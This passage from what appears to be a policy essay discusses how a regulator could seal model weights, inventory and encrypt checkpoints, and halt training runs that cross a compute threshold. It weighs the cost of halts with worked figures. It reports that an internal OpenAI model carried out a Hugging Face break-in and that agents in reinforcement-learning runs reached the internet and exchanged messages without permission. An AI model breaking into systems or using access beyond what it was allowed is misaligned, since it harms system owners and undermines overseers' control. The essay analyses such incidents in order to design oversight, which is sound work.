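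Sealing the weights avoids the first two problems, but OpenAI's experience in July shows that it takes work. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had shut down all work on that family of models and locked down the weights by July 23. On July 25 it stopped training and inference for the model and for others derived from it. On July 29 it found another, little-used checkpoint from the same family and shut that down too. The company moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

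OpenAI had strong reasons to find every copy, but it took six days to find the last one it reported. An authority should therefore ask for a list of checkpoints before a large run starts and have the developer update it automatically. Encryption would also help, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists checkpoint encryption among its security measures for Astra. If a developer encrypted every checkpoint from the beginning, the authority could hold one of the two keys needed to decrypt them, and nobody could use a forgotten copy without the authority's key. The order should also cover other models trained on the sealed model's output, because these can inherit some of its abilities.

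The developer can combine sealing with a return to the last checkpoint below the threshold. In case C, it would seal everything after day 93 and keep using the model from just before the crossing. The authority could then test the sealed version and decide whether to release it or have the developer delete it. Hemp growers face a harsher rule and must destroy or remediate a crop that tests above the THC limit. A sealed model loses value as competitors release better ones, so the law should set a deadline for the authority's decision. If training above the threshold needs only a license, the developer could get the model back automatically if the authority misses the deadline. Under a ban, the model should stay sealed until the authority decides.

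### Stopping just over an arbitrary line

The obvious objection to halting a run is that it makes almost no difference to safety. A model trained with 1.001 × 10²⁶ FLOP is practically the same as one trained with 9.99 × 10²⁵, which its developer could have trained without asking anyone. If the smaller model was safe enough to allow, it is hard to see why stopping the larger one is worth wasting $30 million of chip time.

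The objection is right about the model at the moment of crossing, but a halt keeps the authority's decision open after that. Without one, the authority may spend two weeks studying a model while the developer makes a different one with 15% more compute. By the time the authority decides, the developer may have finished the run, copied the weights and promised the model to customers, and the authority would find it much harder to refuse permission.

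How much this is worth depends on how often the authority would use it. Suppose it would refuse permission or impose conditions after one crossing in 20. If each two-week halt costs $30 million in idle chips, the 20 halts needed to change one decision cost about $600 million. That might be a reasonable price for preventing a catastrophe, but not for obtaining another safety report. With two-day halts, the figure falls to about $85 million. A short automatic halt therefore seems better, with the authority having to justify any extension. Where the authority has no decision to make about the run, as under California's law, a halt would not preserve any choice for it.

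The danger also depends on the kind of training. A model only predicts text during pretraining. In reinforcement learning it may run code and use tools, and OpenAI found that agents in its May and June training runs had reached the internet and exchanged messages without permission. The models behind the Hugging Face break-in were undergoing internal tests, so a rule that only delayed release would not have prevented it. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, but did not mention a similar pause in pretraining in its posts.

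An immediate halt is therefore easiest to justify in case B, which crosses the threshold halfway through reinforcement learning. If cases A and C cross during pretraining, the authority could let the developer continue at its own risk, as long as every new checkpoint is sealed and nobody runs the model except for approved tests. The chips would not sit idle, and the developer would lose the extra training if the authority refused permission. Letting the run continue would be unacceptable under a treaty like MIRI's, whose drafters fear that training itself could pass a point of no return. It would also require the authority to trust the seal for as long as training continues.
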